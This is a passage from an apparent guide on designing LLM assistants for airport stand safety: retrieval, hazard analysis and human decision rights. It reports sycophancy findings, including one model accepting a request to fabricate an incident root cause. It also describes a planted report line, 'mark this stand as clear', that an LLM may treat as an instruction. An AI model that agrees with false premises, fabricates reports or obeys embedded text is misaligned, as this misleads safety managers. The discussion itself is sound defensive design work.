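Even when the oracle correctly declines to answer because it found no records, its response can mislead. A lack of records doesn't show that an operation is safe, and neither does the lack of an alert from an informer. For example, if the manager asks about stand 9 and the oracle finds no wind incidents, the stand may still be unsafe in wind.

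If staff report one event in five and the search finds 90% of the relevant reports, each event has an 18% chance of reaching the answer. If three events have occurred at a stand, the manager has about a 55% chance (0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82) of seeing an empty result. A perfect search would only lower this to 51%, because most of the loss comes from unreported events. The calculation assumes that the events are independent. If all three involved the same crew, who never file reports, the chance of an empty result is higher.

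An empty result also means little unless the user knows how often the situation arose. Stand 9 may have had no aircraft on windy days. The reply should be "no matching reports", followed by what the software searched and, if the data exists, how many arrivals the stand handled in gusts above 30 knots. A failed search needs its own message, because otherwise a lost database connection can look like a clean record.

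### Leading questions

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. In the radiology test, GPT-4o agreed with whichever finding the doctor had supposedly made. A manager who types "the wind trouble at stand 14 is just empty containers, isn't it?" risks getting the same kind of answer.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four LLMs business tasks that each contained a flaw. In the first, success was defined as 100 users in a month for a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide. In the second, a firm had to move half its customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles. In the third, a manager had to invent a plausible root cause for an incident because the customer wanted the report early.

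| Flaw | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurdly low goal | Challenged it | Accepted it | Accepted it | Accepted it |
| Impossible target | Challenged it | Challenged it | Noted it, then worked around it | Accepted it |
| Invented root cause | Challenged it | Challenged it | Challenged it | Accepted it |

Each flaw appeared in only one scenario, and newer versions have replaced these models, so the table is no basis for choosing a supplier. It does show that three of the four models accepted the flaw that looked most like an ordinary business statement, although three refused to fabricate an incident report. Most false assumptions in a safety manager's questions will look just as ordinary.

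RAG does not remove the problem and may hide it. A question about empty containers tends to retrieve reports about empty containers, so the LLM can agree with the manager and cite real evidence without receiving the two reports of windblown cones. The software can reduce this risk by turning the question into a neutral search, here "all wind reports for stand 14", and showing the manager that wording. Testers can check for the problem by phrasing the same question in opposite ways, such as "it's mostly containers, isn't it?" and "it's hardly ever containers, is it?" Both should produce the same reports and count.

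Vague questions are a related risk. In another part of the study, Gemini answered 30 business tasks, each written in three versions with three ambiguities, one or none. Another LLM scored the answers from 1 to 5. Removing all the ambiguities raised the score for following the task's constraints from 3.2 to 4.5 but did not significantly change the score for practicality. A manager therefore cannot tell from a confident, practical answer whether the LLM guessed the meaning of "high winds". The answer has to include the meaning it used, such as gusts of 30 knots or more.

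### The old procedure, quoted correctly

Suppose edition 6 of the ground handling manual set the wind limit for using high loaders at 40 knots, and edition 7 lowered it to 35. The manager asks for the limit, and the oracle quotes edition 6 word for word, with the right page number. The reference passes checks that the source exists, contains the quoted words and supports the answer, even though edition 6 is no longer in force.

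This can happen when someone adds the new edition without removing the old one, particularly if the old wording is closer to the question. It can also happen when the new edition is on the company's website but the software has not yet rebuilt its index. Immordino and colleagues prefer RAG to retraining partly because a company can update its documents without changing the LLM. The company benefits from this only if someone is responsible for updating the index.

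Old editions should be kept, since an investigator may need the procedure that applied on the day of an event. Each passage should have a start date, an end date and an edition number, and questions about current procedures should search only passages in force today. Temporary instructions should be linked to the section they change. If a bulletin limits high loaders to 30 knots until a repair is finished, the manual's 35-knot limit should never appear without the bulletin.

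Whenever a procedure changes, the safety department should ask the oracle about the changed figure on the morning the change takes effect, to check that it answers from the new edition. Managers can also check the edition and date beside the quotation. A manager who knows that edition 7 is out will notice an answer marked "Edition 6", but could miss the error if the oracle gave only a page number.

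### What the manager should see

For the question about high winds, the screen could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Search | Near-miss and damage reports for stand 14 from January 2023 to 18:00 yesterday, with gusts of 30 knots or more. Radio calls and the airport operator's own reports not included. |
| Count | 7 matching reports, all used below. |
| Quotation | "Empty container rolled towards the aircraft", with the full report open beside it. |
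| Inference | Empty containers may move more easily than loaded ones. No report states this. |
| Procedure | The current wind limits, with edition, start date and any temporary changes. |

Ricketts proposes showing sources so that users don't trust the output blindly. Quoting the full passage works better than linking to it, because the manager can check the answer against it without leaving the page. The assistant's inferences need their own label and position on the screen, as readers will otherwise give them the same authority as the quotation above them. The company can also turn inferences off for the oracle role.

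The manager may then ask, "So is it safe to use the stand tomorrow?" A yes or no would be advice, because someone could disobey it. The oracle should give a fixed reply that people wrote in advance: "This assistant does not advise on whether to use a stand. Under the manual, the people named below make that decision. The relevant reports and limits follow." The wording should stay the same however often the manager rephrases the question, even as "What would an experienced manager do?" The oracle can, however, answer a question such as "Are we over the wind limit?" by showing the current limit and the latest gust reading side by side.

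The software has to recognise a decision question before it can give the fixed reply. At Schiphol, an LLM sorted 220 questions into six types and was right about 90% of the time. Most of its mistakes there did little harm, but at that rate one decision question in ten could get through and receive advice. A second check should therefore look for recommendations and risk ratings in the finished answer. Abdulhak and colleagues put a sensible notice on their home page that the system is not a predictive tool, but a manager who has used the page for months will no longer read it. The fixed reply appears when the manager asks a decision question.

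The company should keep its test questions and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the LLM. While Ricketts and colleagues were preparing their paper, ChatGPT moved from version 3.5 to 4 and then to 4o, and they warn that such changes can alter its behaviour without the user's knowledge. Front-line staff should take part in these tests. Singh and colleagues had 11 experts, but no machine operators, compare answers from their two best versions, and they left the question of whether users would accept incorrect advice for future work. Their best version answered eight of 60 questions incorrectly, and it is not yet known how many of these errors a machine operator would have noticed.

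## Building an advisor: recommendations that do not narrow human judgement

The duty safety manager wants to make the wet-weather measure at stand 14 permanent by painting a second waiting line for tractors, ten metres behind the first. The company must first do a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong with the change and deciding what to do about it. For example, waiting tractors might block the service road, or drivers might speed up to make up lost time. An advisor can list hazards like these in a minute. The manager can cross out wrong entries fairly easily, but will find it much harder to notice a missing one.

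### How a draft narrows the search

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI's analysis narrows the thinking of the person who reviews it. The "competence shadow" of the title is the set of hazards that the reviewer no longer considers. Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a value, where 1 would mean no effect:

| Mechanism | Example at stand 14 | Value |
|---|---|---|
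| Framing | The draft is all about collisions, so the manager doesn't think of fire engines that need the road | 0.8 |
| Attention | The manager spends 70% of the effort checking the draft and 30% looking for what it missed | 0.3 |
| Self-doubt | The manager thinks of ice on the new paint, but drops the idea because the AI didn't list it | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Senior managers see a draft appear in a minute and cut the time for the analysis by 40% | 0.6 |

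The effects multiply, so a reviewer keeps 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008, or about a tenth, of their normal ability to find hazards that the draft missed.

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety work. As some evidence for the general direction, Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

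### Four orders of work

Siddique compares four ways of dividing a hazard analysis between people and an AI. In the formulas, H is the share of hazards a person finds alone (85%), A is the share the AI finds alone (65%), and s is the reviewer's remaining ability (0.1008).

| Order of work | Formula | Calculation | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first: the AI drafts and a person reviews | A + (1 − A) × s × H | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 | 68% |
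| Independent: people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − H)ᵏ × (1 − A) | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 | 88% |
| Clerical: people do the analysis and the AI does formatting and cross-references | H × (1 − e × d) | 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 84% |
| Human-first: a person writes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | H + (1 − H) × c × (1 − v) × A | 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 | 90% |

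In the independent order, k is the number of human analysts, and r × b is the share of hazards that everyone misses because of shared blind spots. In the clerical order, e is the chance that real analysis slips into the AI's clerical tasks, and d is the share of hazards this affects. In the human-first order, c is the share of the AI's good suggestions that the person accepts, and v is how much the person's list narrows the AI's search.

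Suppose the second line creates 20 hazards, of which the manager would find 17 working alone. If the manager starts from an AI draft that lists 13, they find on average 0.6 of the other seven, so the final list has about 14. If the manager makes their own list first, the AI then adds about one of the three they missed, so the final list has about 18.

### Checking the model

The 88% for independent work assumes three human analysts, while the other orders have one. With one analyst, the formula gives:

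1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.843

That is about 84%, less than the 85% the person would find without AI. This can't be right, because the merged list contains everything the person found. The formula deducts 12 points for shared blind spots, but the 85% baseline has no such deduction. The same formula gives 87.8% for three analysts without AI and 87.9% with it, so the 88% is nearly all due to having three people.

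The comparison also treats time pressure unevenly. Siddique writes that it affects the first phase of human-first work too, but the human-first formula leaves it out. If the manager loses 40% of the time there as well, H falls from 0.85 to 0.51:

0.51 + 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.67

At 67%, human-first work is no better than AI-first work, so a company that adopts the human-first order and then cuts the hours would lose the whole benefit.

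Siddique also calculates how good an AI must be before reviewing its draft stops doing harm, meaning that the reviewed draft contains at least as many hazards as the person would have found alone. The paper prints the answer as 0.74, but its own formula gives a higher figure:

A = H × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × H) = 0.85 × 0.8992 ÷ 0.9143 = 0.836

If an AI finds 74% of hazards, its list would contain only 76% of them after review, nine percentage points fewer than the person would find alone. A company that relied on the printed figure would switch to AI drafts too early. The paper also has a smaller error in the clerical order, where it gives 0.80 for a badly divided task but the formula gives 0.79.

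Some of the model's simplifications matter more than these errors. It weights every hazard equally, so missing a blocked fire lane counts the same as missing a scuffed kerb. It leaves out false entries, although each one takes time to reject. It also favours AI-first work by assuming that reviewers keep every correct entry in an AI's draft but accept only 70% of the AI's correct suggestions when they have written their own list first.

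### What follows as models improve

With Siddique's other values unchanged, a better AI has very different effects on the two orders:

| Hazards the AI finds alone | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68% | 90% |
| 74% | 76% | 90% |
| 84% | 85% | 91% |
| 91% | 92% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 92% |

AI-first work stops doing harm when the AI's performance reaches about 84%, and it overtakes human-first work at about 91%. Human-first work barely improves as the AI gets better, because the manager rejects three in ten good suggestions and the manager's list narrows the AI's search. Even a perfect AI could add only seven points to human-first work.

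A company with a very good AI can still keep the manager's first judgement. It could have the AI write its own list of hazards without seeing the manager's, and require the manager to respond to every entry. If the manager finds 85% of hazards alone and accepts every correct entry from an AI that finds 95%, the total would rise to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 99%. The real figure would be lower, because people and AIs tend to miss some of the same hazards.

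No company can tell for certain which row of the table applies to it. As Siddique points out, nobody can verify before an operation starts that a hazard list is complete. A company can get a rough idea by testing the AI on changes the company made several years ago. It gives the AI only the information available at the time, then counts how many of the hazards that later came to light are on the AI's list.

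### How good the lists are

Many of the experiments use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which an analyst asks how each instruction in a system could cause harm, for instance if nobody gives it, or if someone gives it too early or for too long. The supervisor's signal that tractors may approach stand 14 is an "unsafe control action" if it comes while the aircraft is still rolling.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked an early ChatGPT 78 such questions about three versions of a water heater. They found something useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, though even that one was far simpler than an airport stand. Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) had experts check unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4,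 and Siddique reports that about half needed correction.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores than earlier work. GPT-4o wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 accident scenarios for an aircraft braking system, and reviewers rated 78% of the actions and 98% of the scenarios correct and useful. However, the braking system comes from the public STPA handbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training. Also, 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to the handbook's example hazards for other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, yet the reviewers counted all 22 as useful.

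These percentages measure how many of the AI's entries are right, whereas Siddique's 65% is the share of all hazards that the AI finds. If there were 20 hazards and an advisor listed three of them and nothing else, it would score 100% on the first measure and 15% on the second. Vendors' accuracy figures are usually the first kind, but the manager at stand 14 needs to know what share of the hazards the AI finds.

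Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring this. They compared ChatGPT's lists of unsafe control actions with published expert analyses of an emergency braking system for cars and a system for managing electricity demand. Given a single request, ChatGPT missed some of the actions the experts had identified. When the researchers led it through the method step by step, it found all of them and some new ones. The longest list came from experts who examined each answer and used it to write the next question.

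In that last arrangement the AI produced a draft first at each step, and the result was still better than the experts' published list. AI-first review can therefore work well if reviewers keep questioning the draft. But this arrangement took the most time and skill of the three, so it is weak evidence that the approach would work for a manager who has only an hour.

A draft can also resemble expert work without being right. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested four LLMs on HAZOP, a method for working out what would happen in a chemical plant if a flow, pressure or other quantity departed from its intended value. The LLMs' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A manager who judges a draft by whether it looks professional would miss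 the invalid scenarios.

The length of a list is no better as a sign of quality. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested models from five suppliers and got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A list of 183 entries also takes much longer to review, which leaves less time to look for hazards it omits.

### Finding hazards and rating them

LLMs are weaker at rating risks than at suggesting hazards. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs, including GPT-5.5, on real industrial analyses of cars that accelerate without the driver's command. Safety engineers had rated each case for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). A fixed table then turned the three ratings into a safety class, much as the risk matrix at stand 14 turns severity and likelihood into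 a rating.

For the safety class, the best LLM scored 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The researchers also wrote a few simple rules based on speed, distance and the type of road user. These rules beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on the safety class and 13 on controllability.

Controllability depends heavily on local detail. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car already slowing down. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision, but the LLM gave the worst controllability rating, and this error alone moved the case up two safety classes. An advisor at stand 14 could make a similar mistake if it doesn't know that drivers there have a clear view of arriving aircraft.

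Wu and colleagues conclude that LLMs often write plausible descriptions of hazards. The LLMs named the people at risk almost perfectly in most tests, but their best score for reproducing the engineers' chain of events was only 0.20 out of 1. They often left out a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

Asking the LLMs to reason step by step made one dangerous error more common. The share of cases that needed special safety measures but that the LLMs put in the lowest class, which needs none, rose from 15% to 41%. Overall accuracy still improved for several models, probably because so many of the cases belonged in the lowest class. Companies therefore need to count ratings that are too low separately in their tests, as they would an informer's misses.

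The study covered only one type of malfunction, and newer models have come out. For now, it supports using an advisor mainly to suggest hazards. If the advisor also rates them, the human-first protocol applies.

### Linking suggestions to past reports

Linking suggestions to real events can make them easier to check. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) presents HaGen, a tool built on about 10,000 voluntary incident reports from US aviation. The analyst chooses an outcome, such as an injury or an emergency landing. An LLM then produces a set of contributing factors and a short story that connects them, and the tool adds links to the most similar reports.

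The researchers tested three small LLMs. In the setup they judged best, 13% of the outputs were invalid because they broke the required format or described the wrong outcome. In a second version, a search algorithm chose the factors and the LLM wrote only the story. The algorithm looked for new combinations whose parts had occurred together in past reports. None of this version's outputs was invalid. The validity check did not cover whether the scenarios made operational sense, so the analyst still had to judge that.

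The second version also gives each scenario a plausibility score based on how many of its parts have a precedent. Suppose the factors are rain and a new driver, and the outcome is a tractor in the restraint area. If past reports link each factor to that outcome, but no report includes both factors, the scenario gets 1 point for the single factors and 0 for the pair, out of a possible 2. A combination that has happened once scores as high as one that has happened 50 times, so the manager must not read the score as a likelihood.

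A bigger problem with using past reports to assess a change is that nobody can have filed a report about a waiting line that doesn't exist yet. Mascia and colleagues measured realism by similarity to past reports, and warned that an event unlike any of them could still be realistic. The advisor should mark which suggestions have no precedent but should not rank them last, since they may include the hazards specific to the new line.

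### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function makes people think a problem through instead of just accepting an AI's answer. The written first judgement in the human-first protocol is one example. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than showing explanations with its recommendations did.

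For the second waiting line, the manager could visit the stand, talk to two drivers and write down hazards on a blank page. The advisor should not supply headings such as "collisions" and "equipment damage", because they would steer the manager's search. The advisor writes its own list separately, and the manager sees it only after saving their own.

Someone then has to merge the lists, and software can miss items that match. In an early version of the tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, the software reported total disagreement between two analyses because they used different names for the same things. The version that replaced it compared words and still found far fewer matches than a comparison based on meaning. Software can also match items that differ. If it treats "service road blocked" and "fire engine can't reach the aircraft" as duplicates, the more serious hazard may disappear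 from the merged list, so a person should confirm each match.

The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the manager lists 12 hazards and the advisor lists 10, with eight on both lists:

Estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

The merged list has 14 hazards, so about one is probably missing. The manager and the advisor may well tend to overlook the same things, which would make this estimate too low, so it is better to treat it as a minimum.

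Each entry should keep a label that shows whether the manager, the advisor or both found it. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even though people thought hard about one and only tidied up an AI's draft for the other. The labels also let the company measure what Siddique had to assume, such as how many of the advisor's good suggestions managers accept.

Managers can get round a forcing function. If any entry unlocks the advisor's list, a busy manager may type only "collision" and press save. One sign of this is that managers' own initial lists get shorter from month to month.

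### Options, objections and uncertainty

A single recommendation gives the manager little to do except agree or disagree. Several options let the manager compare, but only if they differ in substance. The safeguards that Lee and colleagues got from LLMs were mostly procedural, and three versions of "brief the drivers" would not give the manager much choice. The company can instruct the advisor to include at least one physical measure and one that removes the hazard, and always to list keeping the current arrangement as an option.

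| Option | Main reason for it | Main reason against it | What the advisor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint a second line ten metres back | Leaves more room for a tractor that stops late | Waiting tractors may block the service road | How many vehicles use the road at peak times |
| Put a movable barrier at the present line | Doesn't depend on drivers seeing paint in rain | Someone has to move it, and wind may tip it over | Whether the airport operator allows barriers there |
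| Keep tractors off the stand until the aircraft has stopped | Removes the traffic during arrival | Unloading starts later | How many minutes each turnaround would lose |
| Keep the present line | Needs no new training | Four near misses in eleven days | Whether staff have reported every event |

The manager should be able to check the reasons against each option, for example by looking at the road plan or asking the airport operator. Even poor reasons can be useful to an expert. Diemert and Weber found that reviewing ChatGPT's explanations often led them to new insights, including ones that ChatGPT had not mentioned. But they were experienced analysts whose task was to find its errors. A manager who just wants to finish the form may take a fluent explanation as a reason to agree. In *To Trust or to Think*, explanations were the weaker protection against over-reliance.

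It is difficult to express uncertainty consistently in words. Diemert and Weber noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" interchangeably, so a manager could not tell an impossible event from a rare one. A percentage is better only if the company has checked it against past cases, as it should check an informer's threshold. The last column of the table avoids the problem by naming the missing information, which the manager may be able to find.

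None of the hazard-analysis experiments described here compared offering one recommendation with offering several, or tested whether counterarguments or stated uncertainty improved decisions. The case for these features is reasonable but unproven, and a company should be ready to drop any that managers stop reading.

### Checkpoints in the Fraunhofer tool

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has built an LLM tool called AS-PHALT that divides a hazard analysis into phases, with a human review of each result. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes three:

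| Phase | What the tool produces | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | Requirements for the system, from the engineer's short description | Corrects them before any hazards appear |
| 2. Hazards | A structured list based on the corrected description and standard hazard categories | Removes duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the list |
| 3. Assessment | Ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and a safety level calculated from them | Confirms or corrects the ratings |

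The first checkpoint is probably the most valuable. If the tool has assumed that only baggage tractors use the road behind stand 14, the manager can correct one sentence. Without the checkpoint, the same mistake could affect every hazard on the list, and the manager would have to work out why fuel trucks never appear.

SafeTRANS's abstract *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* summarises a trial in a factory where people and robots work together. The structured process produced a better list of hazards than an off-the-shelf LLM and took less expert effort than the usual workshops, but its list was less complete than one made by experts alone. The abstract gives no figures, and Fraunhofer IKS's *AS-PHALT* presents the tool as a proof of concept.

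Siddique's model would predict this loss of completeness. The engineer reviews the hazards the tool lists but doesn't write a separate list first, so the process is still AI-first despite its checkpoints. A company could fix this by adding a step between phases 1 and 2 in which the engineer lists hazards from the corrected description. It should also take particular care with phase 3, since the LLMs that Wu and colleagues tested were weak at this kind of rating.

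Tetteh and colleagues use software to make some omissions visible. For every instruction in the system and every way it could be unsafe, their tool creates an empty slot. The LLM must fill the slot with a hazard or explain why none applies. At stand 14, an empty slot for "the supervisor's signal comes too late" would remind the manager to think about drivers who hurry. But the slots cover only instructions in the description, so the tool won't remind anyone about a vehicle that the description leaves out.

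Their tool also checks the finished analysis for faults such as vague wording, overconfidence and unverified references to standards. If it finds any, the engineer can still read and correct the analysis, but must write down a reason before exporting it as a PDF or emailing it. This is a sensible rule for an advisor too, because a draft is hard to withdraw once the accountable manager has received it.

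### Time and acceptance

All of this takes time, and companies often buy an advisor to save time. According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants claim that AI can cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. Siddique's own example for the clerical order assumes a 30% saving, and only on the clerical work. Independent analysis by three people takes the most time, and judging by the model, the AI then adds almost nothing.

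Managers may also dislike the features that help them most. *To Trust or to Think* found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. Cognitive forcing also helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding thinking, more than it helped others. A company shouldn't assume that a forced first judgement will protect every manager equally.

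For the same reason, satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose between designs. Another Fraunhofer institute, IESE, reports that engineers who used its LLM tool for risk assessment felt more confident in the quality of their analysis because the tool gave detailed reasoning and examples. Detailed reasoning can raise confidence even when the analysis is no better.

The company can save time by reserving the full procedure for changes that could injure someone or would be hard to reverse. The second waiting line qualifies, because drivers will follow it for years. Two hours would be a modest amount of time to spend on it, with an hour for the manager's own list, half an hour for the advisor's and half an hour to compare them. For a change like moving a set of cones for one afternoon, the manager can do a short analysis alone and let the assistant fill in the form.

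If managers complain that writing the first list is a waste of time, the company can check the labels on past analyses. If the managers found real hazards that the advisor had missed, say 14 in ten analyses, the company can show them those hazards. If they found none, the complaint may be justified for that type of change, or the managers may have stopped trying. Someone should read their first lists to find out which.

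## Placing the final decision with a person

The duty safety manager has five near-miss reports, a rain warning and a list of options on the screen, and must tell the drivers whether they may go back to stand 14. The company's manual gives the manager that decision. But *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* points out that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. A manager with forty seconds, no other source of information and a target for punctual departures will nearly always follow the suggestion on the screen, even though the manual gives the manager the final decision.

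### What real authority needs

A named person should make the final decision. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes how many organisations take part in decisions about power grids, railways and air traffic. In air traffic management, the final decision still typically rests with one supervisor or controller, and power grid rules determine the lead operator in advance. At stand 14, the final decision rests with whoever accepted the role in the log at handover. The log must give a person's name, not just "Operations", and if two managers are on duty, it must show which one has stand 14.

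That person must be able to refuse the assistant's proposal without choosing another from its list. A screen with only "accept" and "remind me later" does not let the manager refuse. Neither does a screen that lets the manager change the waiting distance for tractors but not reject the second waiting line altogether.

Time is easier to measure. Mussi and colleagues use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

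Last Time To Decide = deadline − time needed to act

Time to judge = Last Time To Decide − time the output arrives

As with the escalation of warnings, the company works backwards from the aircraft's arrival to find how long the manager has to decide. If the aircraft is due at 16:10 and clearing the tractors takes five minutes, the manager must decide by 16:05, so a proposal that arrives at 15:58 leaves seven minutes. If opening the source report and calling the supervisor takes six minutes, that is enough for one proposal, but two at once would need twelve. The company then has to send proposals earlier, add a second person or agree on a fallback in advance.

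The same calculation applies to a whole shift. If the assistant makes 24 recommendations and each takes ten minutes to check, the manager needs four hours to check them all. With only 90 minutes to spare, even a conscientious manager can check nine and will sign the other 15 without assessing them.

The manager also needs information that has not passed through the assistant. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, expects operators to catch wrong AI output by comparing it with other sources. The comparison fails if those sources depend on the same software. If the assistant misreads a driver's report and bases both the summary and the risk rating on that misreading, the two will agree and both be wrong. A call to the supervisor is an independent check if the supervisor has looked at the stand and not at the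 same dashboard.

Competent operators can recognise a bad answer as well as use the software. Adelard asks whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to identify incorrect information, and warns that companies may introduce AI to raise throughput or employ less skilled, cheaper staff. A handler that replaces experienced duty safety managers with newcomers because the assistant covers the procedures loses the people who could tell when its answers are wrong.

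Finally, a reasoned refusal must not harm the manager who makes it. Adelard distinguishes detecting a problem (being concerned that something may be wrong) from detecting an error (knowing that it is), and wants operators to raise concerns even when an investigation may find no fault. If the delay report gives "safety manager overruled system" as the cause of a late departure, but nobody records the delays that follow an accepted proposal, managers will learn to accept whatever the system proposes. Rejection rates are useful for reviewing the assistant, but they should never appear in a manager's performance review.

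IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that companies often document human oversight with an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who holds a post, but not how much time that person had to make a decision.

### Who may stop work and who may restart it

The company can set out the decision rights for stand 14 in one table. The station manager listed there runs the company's operation at the airport.

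| Decision | Who may make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a vehicle or a task at the stand | Anyone there, including staff of other companies | No reason needed at the time |
| Keep the company's vehicles away for the rest of the shift | Duty safety manager | Reason in the log |
| Restart work | Duty safety manager named in the log | The supervisor has checked the stand in person |
| Accept a remaining risk that is tolerable | Station manager | Written measures and a review date |
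| Accept a remaining risk that is intolerable | Nobody | Work stays stopped until new measures lower the risk |
| Close the stand to aircraft or reopen it | Airport operator | The duty safety manager may ask for closure and gives the reasons |
| Switch off the assistant | Duty safety manager | Staff change to the procedure for working without it |
| Switch it on again | Safety manager | Someone has found and dealt with the cause |

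The assistant appears only as something people can switch off. Its warning can be a good reason to stop work, but the absence of one is never a reason to restart.

The rules deliberately let anyone stop work but only one named person restart it. Suppose five people are near the stand, each judging it independently, and each has a 60% chance of noticing a hazard. If any of them may stop work, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Suppose also that, after a stop, each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that the stand is clear. If any of them may restart work, the chance that somebody wrongly does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If only one named person may restart it, the chance is 10%.

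Letting anyone stop work also produces more needless stops. If each of the five people has a 2% chance of stopping work for nothing, the combined chance is about 10%. A needless stop usually wastes only a few minutes. These figures assume that the five judge independently. In practice, people working in the same conditions miss some of the same things, so letting many people stop work helps less, and letting many people restart it is less dangerous, than the figures suggest.

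The shift supervisor, who has to get the aircraft away on time, should not decide whether work restarts. If the duty safety manager can't be reached, the deputy named in the log decides, and if neither answers, the stop remains in force. The person who called the stop should hear why work resumed. Otherwise a driver who stopped work for a good reason may conclude that nobody listened.

Accepting the remaining risk is a separate decision from restarting work. The duty safety manager can let work resume after confirming that the tractors are behind the line and the aircraft has parked. Someone with the authority to pay for a barrier should decide whether the company can accept relying on painted lines in wet weather for the next six months.

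### Technical limits on the assistant

A table of rights is easier to enforce if the software cannot exceed those rights. The assistant should have read-only access to reports, weather data, rosters and procedures, preferably through a copy. This matters more with an LLM than with ordinary software, because an LLM may treat text in a document as an instruction. With read-only access, a report that contained the sentence "mark this stand as clear", by accident or malice, could corrupt an answer but not change the record.

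The assistant should also have no path to equipment. Its outputs should end only at screens, printed pages or messages to people. Indirect connections are harder to find than direct ones. For example, the assistant might write a stand's status to a shared table, and a colleague might later connect an automatic gate to that table. Each system would look harmless in its own documentation. Someone therefore has to trace every output to its endpoint, and do so again whenever another department connects new software.

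Approval needs a personal login, because nobody can tell from the log who pressed "accept" when staff share an account called "shift". The assistant's account must not have permission to approve proposals. Each approval should apply to only one version of a proposal. If the manager approves a ten-metre hold until 17:00 and the assistant then changes the proposal to five metres, the old approval should lapse.

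The form should ask managers for a reason whether they accept or reject the recommendation. Many systems require one only for a rejection, which makes accepting easier. A useful reason shows what the manager checked, such as "Supervisor confirms there is room behind the line", whereas "As recommended" doesn't show that the manager checked anything.

The company also needs a way to work without the assistant. Adelard notes that a conventional backup system is unlikely to be able to take over what an AI does, so any handover will probably be to a person. At stand 14, that person needs a radio, a telephone list, the stand records and current procedures that open without the assistant. Working one shift a month without the assistant would show whether the documents are up to date and give managers practice in work they might otherwise forget how to do.

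### When refusing needs a defence

Even good software cannot prevent colleagues from treating the assistant's output as an order. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, studied how such expectations arise. They interviewed 16 US workers who had used workplace AI for at least three months: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work or decisions an AI helped to direct. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then asked who issued the decision in each case, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

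They found three roles. In the "assistant" role, the AI supported a decision that the worker made and answered for. In the "arbiter" role, the AI made the decision and the worker explained it. For example, loan software refused customers, who then asked the bank employee why. In the "manager" role, the AI's output became the default for everyone's work, through formal checks in some workplaces and through colleagues' expectations in others.

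| Role in the study | How it could arise at stand 14 | What staff would then need |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The duty safety manager rejects proposals as routinely as accepting them | Evidence to compare with their own judgement |
| Arbiter | A company rule bars vehicles from any stand with a red score, and the duty safety manager has to tell the airline why its bags are late | Reasons they can pass on, and a way to correct a case the score got wrong |
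| Manager | The duty safety manager may change a proposed waiting distance, but has to defend the change to the station manager | A view of the pattern over many decisions, and a way to challenge it |

All three could use the same software, which never touches a tractor. The company's rules and habits would make the difference.

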